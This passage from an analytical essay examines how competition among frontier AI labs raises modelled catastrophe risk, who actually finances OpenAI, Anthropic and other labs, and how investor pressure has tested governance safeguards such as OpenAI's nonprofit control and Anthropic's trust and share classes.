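(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (share of the value lost if the rival wins)

Suppose a small cut in safety spending makes the lab's AI 1% less likely to be safe, in relative terms, and the lab 2% more likely to win. The ratio of the safety loss to the gain in the chance of winning is a half, so the cut makes sense only to leaders who think a rival's victory would destroy more than half of the value. Leaders who trust their rivals would not cut safety spending. Under this rule, a founder's opinion of the other founders could matter more than the terms of an investor's contract.

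### A calibrated estimate

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much danger the race adds. Its model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three. Gan compares labs that each choose their own share with labs under a common rule, a single share set to maximise their joint profit.

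| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Delay helps in this model because safety researchers learn more before the most dangerous stage. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the three labs would require if they decided together. This is partly because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, but mainly because a lab with a head start gains a lot by taking the prize from the others, even though the three combined gain nothing.

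The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the reward for arriving early at the level that would make labs spend half their computing power on research. The evidence is therefore the gap between 75% and 6%, the size of which also depends on the inputs. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. If arriving early matters half as much, the risk from racing is 49%. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes the labs behave as Gan assumes.

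The common rule is also hard to imagine in practice, since the labs would almost stop improving their models for nearly six years. With delay limited to 12 months, the best common rule lowers the risk only to 47%. The 6% is an ideal, though a common rule still does better in all the cases Gan reports.

### If this view is right

If rivalry sets the pace, changing who owns the labs would change little. A lab owned by a charity or by pension funds would face the same choice as Lab A. In Polborn's model (not the later one with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda), the danger depends only on the least careful lab. A lab that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so every lab ends up as reckless as the one that most wants to win, even if some care much more about safety.

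Gan's results suggest that a careful owner can do more to reduce risk. If one of the three labs alone slows to the common-rule level, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it would be a large one for the owners of a single company to bring about.

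This view supports measures that bind every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think it may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a common rule would let each of them slow down without falling behind. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

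### Investors and the number of racing labs

The racing models take the competitors and their resources as given, and investors supply much of both. In Gan's model, each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, but someone has to pay for that growth. Without outside money, Anthropic, OpenAI and Thinking Machines could not have joined the race. In Gan's calculation, adding a third lab to a two-lab race raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, more than one lab's restraint lowers it.

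Polborn's model implies that if the most reckless lab sets the level of risk for everyone, a single investor can make the whole industry more dangerous by funding one reckless founder, however cautious the other investors are.

However, the models disagree about whether more labs make the race worse. In Polborn's model, two rivals are the worst case, as long as each lab fears a catastrophe more than it values winning. With many competitors, taking slightly more risk is less likely to decide who wins, so each lab has less reason to do it. If labs value the prize more than they fear disaster, three can be worse than two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more money always speeds up AGI, but that its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk.

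Investors' control over the number of labs has limits too. Google and Meta can pay for frontier models out of their profits, so there would be a race even if every venture fund refused to take part. Investors as a group can decide whether a new lab joins the race, but when one fund turns a lab down, another usually takes its place, which is why founders can demand the terms that Murati got.

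## How much of the money for frontier AI is venture money

Economists who praise venture capital and law professors who blame it have much the same kind of company in mind, a start-up that depends on money from venture funds. DeepMind was one in its first years, and several young labs are now. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more than any of them, but for most of their history neither has depended on venture funds. Published totals for "venture funding" obscure this because they include money from anyone who buys new shares in a start-up.

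### Who paid for the first models

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their backers included Founders Fund, the venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, and Horizons Ventures, which invests the fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested their own money. According to press reports, the investors supplied about $50 million in total before Google bought the company in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million. Google, and later its parent, Alphabet, then funded DeepMind. In 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, more than twenty times what the early investors had supplied.

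OpenAI began in December 2015 with donors instead of investors. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and others. The nonprofit collected much less, by OpenAI's later account under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Thiel and Hoffman were venture investors, but donors get no shares, so even an enormous success would have earned them nothing. OpenAI's funders therefore had no financial incentive to seek a few large wins during its first three years.

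In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. Khosla Ventures put in $50 million, and a few months later Microsoft agreed to put in $1 billion. By January 2023, Microsoft had promised about $13 billion in total.

Anthropic's record is more mixed:

| Period | Announced investment | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | $0.7 billion | Tallinn and other wealthy individuals, then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
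| 2023–2024 | About $11.6 billion | Amazon and Google, with smaller sums from the venture firms Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures |
| 2025 | $16.5 billion in two rounds | Lightspeed, the mutual fund company Fidelity and ICONIQ, which manages money for wealthy technology families |
| January–June 2026 | $95 billion in two rounds | Hedge funds, state-owned funds, venture firms, cloud companies and chip makers |

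These figures add up to about $124 billion, which agrees with the total for Anthropic at the end of June in PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, puts the amount raised at $141 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's October prospectus. The gap probably comes from different ways of counting promised money and convertible debt.

Amazon and Google supplied about five-sixths of Anthropic's money through the end of 2024. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Amazon's part at $8 billion, and Google had promised a little over $2 billion. The 2023 round that Spark led totaled $450 million. Anthropic looked most like an ordinary venture-backed company in March 2025, when Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round, but by then it already had a popular product and backing from two cloud companies.

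Musk's xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024 from venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, together with Fidelity, Nvidia and state-owned funds from the Gulf. It raised another $20 billion in January 2026, when Nvidia, the Qatari state fund and Abu Dhabi's MGX took part again. In the same quarter SpaceX bought the lab for $250 billion, which gave xAI a parent that could borrow and sell shares to the public.

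### What venture statistics count

PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry's trade group, jointly count venture deals. They include any equity investment in a start-up from an outside source, whether the buyer is an angel, a venture fund, a corporation or any other institution. If Amazon bought $10 billion of new Saltmarsh shares and a venture fund bought $10 million in the same round, PitchBook would record a venture deal of $10.01 billion.

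Even the venture industry's own figures mix venture money with money from other investors. In announcing its yearbook, the NVCA (2026) credited American venture firms with closing deals worth $320 billion in 2025, a year in which American venture funds raised $74.9 billion. The NVCA mentioned in the same announcement that hedge funds, state-owned funds and corporations supplied a growing share of the $320 billion.

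A second statistic is misleading in the other direction. PitchBook calls corporations, private equity firms, hedge funds, mutual funds and state-owned funds "nontraditional" investors. Deals that included at least one of them were worth $379.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 92% of the American total of $412.7 billion. PitchBook counts the full value of a deal even if the nontraditional investor contributed only a small part of it. The remaining 8%, about $33 billion, is therefore the value of rounds without any known nontraditional investor, not the total that venture funds supplied.

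The gap is widest in the largest rounds. In the first half of 2026, nontraditional investors joined about one in six pre-seed and seed deals, the earliest stages. At the latest stage, which PitchBook calls venture growth, the deals they joined made up 98.9% of the money invested.

A better test is to compare what American venture funds raised from their limited partners with the value of American venture deals, because a fund can invest only the money it receives.

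| Period | Raised by venture funds | Value of venture deals | Funds raised as a share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | $336 billion | $660 billion | 51% |
| 2021–2024 | $616 billion | $977 billion | 63% |
| 2025 to June 2026 | $147 billion | $732 billion | 20% |

The 20% is only an approximate measure of the venture funds' share. Funds spend their money over several years, so some of what they raised in 2022 went into deals in 2025. PitchBook also classes funds that specialise in large, late investments as private equity, so the first column leaves them out. But even if a fifth of the money raised in 2021–2024 was still unspent at the start of 2025, and the funds put all of that and everything they raised afterwards into American start-ups by June 2026, they would have supplied only 37% of the total, and less after fees.

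In the years when the labs raised most of their money, venture funds probably supplied between a fifth and two-fifths of the funding recorded as venture capital. Their share of the labs' own rounds was almost certainly lower, because the largest corporate investments went to the labs.

### The 2026 totals

Start-ups worldwide raised a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to the data company Crunchbase. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of it, or 43% (Riley 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round, and Anthropic raised $30 billion and $65 billion in two.

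AI companies received $102 billion of the $159 billion in venture funding in the third quarter, or 64%, according to Crunchbase figures reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The largest rounds, including those of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, and Databricks, which sells data software, were $5 billion each. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they took only about a third of the total, compared with 53% for 16 such rounds in the second quarter. Venture funding outside the two giants is therefore large, still goes mostly to AI, and is more evenly spread than the half-year figures suggest.

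The quarters add up to $669 billion for nine months, almost a third of which went to OpenAI and Anthropic in three rounds. Other sources' totals differ by less than 10%, which doesn't affect the question of who paid. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives $698 billion for the same period. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports the accounting firm KPMG's count of $170.9 billion for the third quarter. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026) gives $286 billion for the first quarter, compared with Crunchbase's $305 billion.

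The totals also change after publication, because some deals are reported late. International Business Times reported that third-quarter funding was 25% below the second quarter's. That implies a second-quarter total of about $212 billion, compared with the $205 billion Crunchbase first published.

Anthropic's $13 billion round was 13% of the $97 billion in global venture funding in the third quarter of 2025. The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reported Anthropic's share as 29%, which fits only as a share of the money that went to AI companies.

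### OpenAI's $122 billion

OpenAI announced its largest round in February 2026 and closed it in March, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. It published the sums promised by the three largest investors:

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | 41% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 25% |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | 25% |
| Everybody else | $12 billion | 10% |

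The last row includes more than $3 billion that OpenAI raised from individuals through banks. That leaves less than $9 billion for venture firms, hedge funds, mutual funds, MGX and other institutions. If venture funds had supplied all of that, their share would have been 7%. Since T. Rowe Price and MGX were also among the buyers, their share was more likely 3% or 4%.

The answer depends heavily on whether SoftBank counts as a venture investor. The Japanese technology group invests in start-ups all over the world, and many people would call it one. Its first Vision Fund did have outside limited partners. But SoftBank paid for its OpenAI shares almost entirely with its own money and with borrowing, so its managers aren't risking a pension fund's capital in return for a fifth of the profits. Counting SoftBank as a venture fund raises the maximum venture share of the round from 7% to 32%.

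The longer record looks similar. According to PitchBook, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion by the end of June 2026. Microsoft promised about $13 billion of this, Amazon $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and SoftBank about $60 billion over two rounds, which makes $153 billion, or 84%. Venture funds could have supplied at most the other 16%, which also included money from many other kinds of investor. Amazon had to pay only $15 billion at the start, and its other $35 billion depended on conditions. If Amazon never paid the rest, venture funds' maximum share would rise to 20%.

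A later round had a different mix of investors. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI received $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the full round at up to $20 billion and names the hedge fund manager Coatue and T. Rowe Price as investors in the first instalment. SoftBank, a group from the United Arab Emirates and three venture firms (Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz) also took part, but no cloud company or chip maker is listed. The leading investors were still Coatue and the Emirati group, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, so the venture firms were joining a round that others had organised.

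### Anthropic's $65 billion

Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, is harder to divide because the company didn't publish what each investor paid. Amazon and Google account for $15 billion, which they had promised before the round. That matches the first payments in their April deals, $5 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google. PitchBook-NVCA point out that headlines about a $65 billion round therefore overstated the new money. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the private-share marketplace Augment, reports that the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also took part.

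That leaves a little under $50 billion, or at most 77% of the round, for financial investors of every kind. Venture funds can't have supplied all of it, because they would have had to put over two-thirds of everything American venture funds raised in the first half of 2026 into one company. If they had put in a tenth of what they raised between January 2025 and June 2026, they would have supplied about $15 billion, or 23% of the round.

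Even a tenth is a lot to put into one investment. But venture firms can get around their usual cap on a single company by raising separate money for one deal, and PitchBook's fundraising count excludes late-stage funds. A fair guess is that venture firms supplied between a tenth and a quarter of the round, several times their share of OpenAI's round.

Ownership is a second way to measure who financed a lab, and it gives early investors more weight because they paid less per share. Anthropic's IPO filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each own less than 2%, a stake worth about $25 billion at the IPO price.

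Amazon's investment in Anthropic has done as well as a venture fund would hope, though nobody at Amazon earns carried interest on the gain. Fortune reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, about twice the $8 billion it had invested by then.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, and its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. So investors' money has covered a net cost of only about $10 billion since 2021, and customers have paid for the rest. Most of that net cost came in the years when Amazon and Google were the main backers. Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, nearly six times what the company has ever raised, so customers or new investors will have to pay for most of it.

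### How few venture firms hold the important stakes

The venture money that does reach the labs comes from a small group of firms. In October 2026 Ilya Strebulaev, who teaches finance at Stanford, and a co-author published a ranking of venture firms by their investments in American AI companies. They reviewed 2,254 companies, classed 706 as AI businesses and gave each venture firm points for its stakes in them, with more points for stakes in more valuable companies. Ten firms earned 60% of the top hundred's points, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking* (2026).

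Andreessen Horowitz leads with 22,509 points, followed by Lightspeed with 14,422, Menlo with 13,464 and Sequoia with 10,855. The first three hold 29% of the top hundred's points, so the total is roughly 174,000. On that total, the ninety firms outside the top ten average about 770 points each, and Andreessen Horowitz has nearly thirty times that average.

The points don't correspond directly to dollars, because the model also accounts for dilution, the help an investor gives and how a firm shares credit with its individual partners. It relies on the valuations of companies that are still private, and the two authors warn that these may fall. Investments made since 2023 earned 80% of the points, so the ranking mostly reflects who invested in the current boom, whose outcome is still unknown. It also ranks venture firms only against one another, so it doesn't show how small their stakes are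 next to Amazon's.

Fundraising figures show the same concentration and don't depend on a model. Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund raised $34.8 billion in the first half of 2026, 48% of the total for American venture funds. In the first quarter, five firms raised 73% of the total, according to PitchBook-NVCA. First-time funds raised $3.4 billion in the half-year. Limited partners have received little cash from older funds, and they are investing what they have with managers they already know.

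The concentration of venture money in a few firms matters for the claim that venture capital works because many investors decide separately. Lerner and Nanda were already worried when 50 firms raised half the money. Andreessen Horowitz alone has backed OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and the French lab Mistral. A founder whom three or four large firms turn down may find it hard to raise the first billion elsewhere, unless a chip maker, a state-owned fund or a billionaire steps in. Such investors have become common, so venture firms have less power to keep a lab out of the race than their rankings suggest.

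### What the big technology companies spend

Google and Meta build frontier models without selling shares in a lab to anyone. Microsoft and Amazon train models of their own and also own large parts of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their budgets dwarf the venture industry's. These are the capital spending plans that the companies gave early in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion |
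| Alphabet | $175–185 billion |
| Microsoft | About $150 billion a year, at its pace in late 2025 |
| Meta | $115–135 billion |

The total is around $655 billion. At that rate, the four companies spend as much in about six weeks as all American venture funds raised, for every industry, in the first half of 2026.

The comparison slightly overstates the big companies' share. Their capital spending pays for warehouses and ordinary data centres as well as AI, and much of the computing power goes to customers, including the labs. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, so adding Amazon's spending to Anthropic's would count some of the money twice. But capital spending also leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity.

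Most of this money comes from the companies' profits, but they have started to need outside money too. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Lenders and public shareholders know what they are investing in, and unlike investors in a venture fund, they don't expect a fund manager to return their cash within ten years.

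### Which labs and which years

Venture capital was a main source of money for DeepMind from 2010 to 2013, alongside a few rich individuals, and it has been a main source for several labs founded since 2023. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence both relied on venture firms for their early money, though Nvidia has invested in both. Mistral also started with venture money in 2023, but ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, put up €1.3 billion of Mistral's €1.7 billion round in 2025.

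Venture capital has never been OpenAI's main source of money, which came mostly from donors at first and later from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Venture firms supplied part of Anthropic's funding in the spring of 2023 and in 2025, and some of xAI's in 2024. They have not funded DeepMind since its sale to Google, and they have never funded Meta's AI work. The Chinese lab DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund until it raised outside money in 2026.

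Early money matters more than its share of the total suggests, because the first $100 million decides whether a lab exists at all, while the next $100 billion only decides how big it gets. Donors, not venture firms, supplied that early money at OpenAI, and Tallinn and other individuals did at Anthropic. Khosla and Spark invested at the second stage, when each lab had a team and some results, and within months a cloud company had agreed to invest many times more.

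The critics' theory also needs correcting. Carried interest, the ten-year deadline and the fund's spread of bets explain why a venture manager might want a lab to gamble, but at OpenAI they apply to investors who supplied at most a fifth of the money. The rest came mainly from strategic investors, who can earn from a lab's growth even if its shares never pay off. They may well want the labs to move fast, but for reasons other than carried interest.

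## Whether investors have changed how labs are governed

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up safeguards against their investors before raising most of their money. OpenAI capped investors' returns and kept a nonprofit in charge. Anthropic gave an outside trust the right to choose most of its directors. Investors have since publicly challenged OpenAI's safeguards, but they have not yet done so with Anthropic's.

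### OpenAI's cap on returns

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that would take investors' money. Investors in its first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore collect at most $1 billion. Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of the company, and ignore dilution:

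| Value of the company | Value of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | $1 billion | $11.5 billion |

The last row uses OpenAI's valuation in November 2026. If later rounds had halved the investor's stake, the cap would have taken effect at a valuation of $200 billion instead of $100 billion.

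The cap cost an investor in 2019 more if they thought a larger success was possible. Under the power-law formula, a 100-fold cap reduces the average return by about 0.5% if the exponent is 2, about 7% if it is 1.5, and a third if it is 1.2. An investor who saw OpenAI as an ordinary start-up therefore gave up almost nothing, while one who expected it to become one of the world's most valuable companies gave up a lot.

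OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was supposed to weaken their interest in profit. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the law scholar Weiss doubts that it could, partly because a cap on share profits doesn't limit the other benefits strategic investors want, such as early access to technology or new markets for their own products. Microsoft is the obvious example. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

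Weiss's other reason is that people whose gains are capped become wary of any plan that gives up value now for more later, and extra safety work is often such a plan. Suppose the investor above holds 1% of a company worth $100 billion. A long delay for testing could, with equal odds, leave the company worth $80 billion, because rivals took its customers, or $300 billion, because customers came to trust it more than the rivals. An uncapped stake is worth $1 billion without the delay and $1.9 billion on average with it. A stake capped at $1 billion is worth only $900 million on average with the delay, so the capped investor would oppose it.

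The arithmetic is right, but a rushed release with the same payoffs would deter the capped investor just as much. If labs are usually tempted to move too fast, the cap probably did more good than harm, at least with investors who cared about their shares.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's control over OpenAI had its first serious test on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft reportedly heard about the decision minutes before the public did.

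The investors had very little formal power. None had a board seat, and OpenAI's operating agreement had warned them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Some reportedly explored a lawsuit. Others, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft made its job offer to Altman public on 20 November, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. The board agreed to his return the next day. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following July.

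Many of the employees had money at stake. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. Loyalty to Altman, fear for the company and the wish to sell shares all gave employees reason to want him back, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, led the board to dismiss the chief executive (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*), so the common account of profit beating safety goes beyond the evidence. But the power to dismiss the chief executive was the board's main means of enforcing a decision about safety, and it failed the first time the directors used it. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The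 Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

Britain's competition regulator examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. That also seems to describe Microsoft's position during the five days in November 2023 between Sam Altman's firing and his return as OpenAI's chief executive.

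### Money that depended on restructuring

Investors got more from OpenAI by attaching conditions to their funding. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't become a conventional for-profit company within two years. When SoftBank announced a round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, it disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

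OpenAI was unusually direct in saying that investors wanted a safeguard removed. When it proposed the change in December 2024, it explained that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

The proposal went further than the cap and would have made the nonprofit a shareholder in a company it no longer ran. In April 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates published a letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, to stop the plan. The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

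| | From 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not capped | Not capped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value set by advisers | 26% of the shares, and more if the company's value rises over tenfold in 15 years |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit | The shareholders | The nonprofit |

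The investors got the financial terms they asked for, but the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI because two elected officials insisted on it. SoftBank still paid the full amount. That suggests it cared more about uncapped shares than about who chose the directors, though it may also have judged that the nonprofit would rarely interfere.

It's hard to say whether the nonprofit got a good price for giving up the cap. OpenAI never published the full terms for its later investors, so outsiders can't work out how much the nonprofit would have received under the cap at today's valuation. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring.

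The attorneys general also got some new safeguards. OpenAI's agreement with California lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

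Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position, and that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little. OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

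Investors may continue to exert pressure. A critic of OpenAI's restructuring told Fortune (2026) that the company might well ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good price.

### Two explanations of why safeguards weaken

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for their theory of why companies with a social purpose tend to lose it. Suppose a company could make more money by polluting, and a bidder who plans to do so offers its shareholders $110 for each $100 share. A shareholder with one share might pay $50 to stop the pollution. But if that share has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth half a cent to them, and selling is worth $10. So even shareholders who oppose the pollution sell, and managers who expect this pollute first to keep their jobs. Hart and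 Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, for instance with special voting shares or a board like a charitable foundation's.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic. It mainly argues that both labs protected themselves against the wrong people. They limited their shareholders' power but depended on scarce researchers and on large technology companies for computing power, and they had promised both groups a big share of future profits. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". The events of 2023 fit this account well, since a supplier and the staff defeated the board while the ordinary shareholders mostly looked on.

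Weiss, who coined "aligned structuring" for these arrangements, agrees that informal power can override formal rights, and adds that a careful director may reasonably give in to it because the lab would otherwise fail. Weiss also points out that, profit aside, outside directors know less about the technology than the founders do, so they may overlook a danger that an insider would have caught.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter favours stronger defences, aimed at everyone paid in shares. But Weiss thinks the defences may do more harm than good if they drive away money and talent, and doubts that regulators should require them or worry whenever a lab weakens one. Weiss also thinks a lab gains little by becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public interest against profit. Delaware's courts already let directors of ordinary companies spend money on safety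 if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value.

OpenAI's 2024 explanation supports Weiss's worry that unusual governance deters investors. Fundraising since then weakens that worry, because Anthropic has raised more than $120 billion with its trust in place, and OpenAI closed its largest round under the nonprofit's control. It may still hold for a lab that investors are less eager to back.

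The attorneys general had more effect on OpenAI than any clause in its own rules, but neither work discusses them much. They could step in because a charity owned the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

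Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees' independence would let them weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. The trust at first chose a minority of the directors, and since February 2026 it has had the right to choose most of them.

For the IPO, Anthropic described five classes of stock in the registration document that it filed in October 2026:

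| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and financial investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
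| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The strategic investors paid for a large part of Anthropic but have almost no formal say in how it is run. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and two other chip companies or their affiliates joined Google in buying another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the IPO. They can't gain votes by holding the shares longer, because Class N shares convert to Class A only when sold to a buyer unconnected with the holder.

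Ordinary shareholders gave up their say more recently. Until the IPO, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, and common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October, describes this arrangement. Now the general vote fills all three seats, and a single share held by the founders decides that vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result.

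Anthropic's existing shareholders had to approve the founders' voting control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They did so even though Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. At Anthropic, at least, investors were willing to give up control in order to hold shares.

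Investors may also have thought that accepting a dual-class structure would cost them nothing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures on technology IPOs since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with several classes of shares returned roughly 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, and those with only one class returned 2.4 points less. But founders of very promising companies are the ones who can demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the gains.

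### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders hold a share that lets them decide any general shareholder vote, such as one on selling the company, and elect three directors. If most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but they can keep the share afterward because it doesn't depend on how much stock they own.

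Anthropic's trust elects four directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. A majority of the board could dismiss Dario Amodei, so the trust has indirect influence over who runs the company. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring a decision about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

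The trust's right to choose most of the directors gives it a majority only when it fills the seats. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. In those months the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei on most questions, although the trust could have changed that at any time by filling the seat.

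Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic had planned for the employees' class to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). This arrangement looks like the weak point the *Harvard Law Review* chapter would predict. At OpenAI, the employees needed a rival employer and a threat to resign to defeat the board. Anthropic has given its employees, whose wealth depends on its share price, a formal part in overruling the body that is supposed to look past the share price. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, though, so they might side with the trust.

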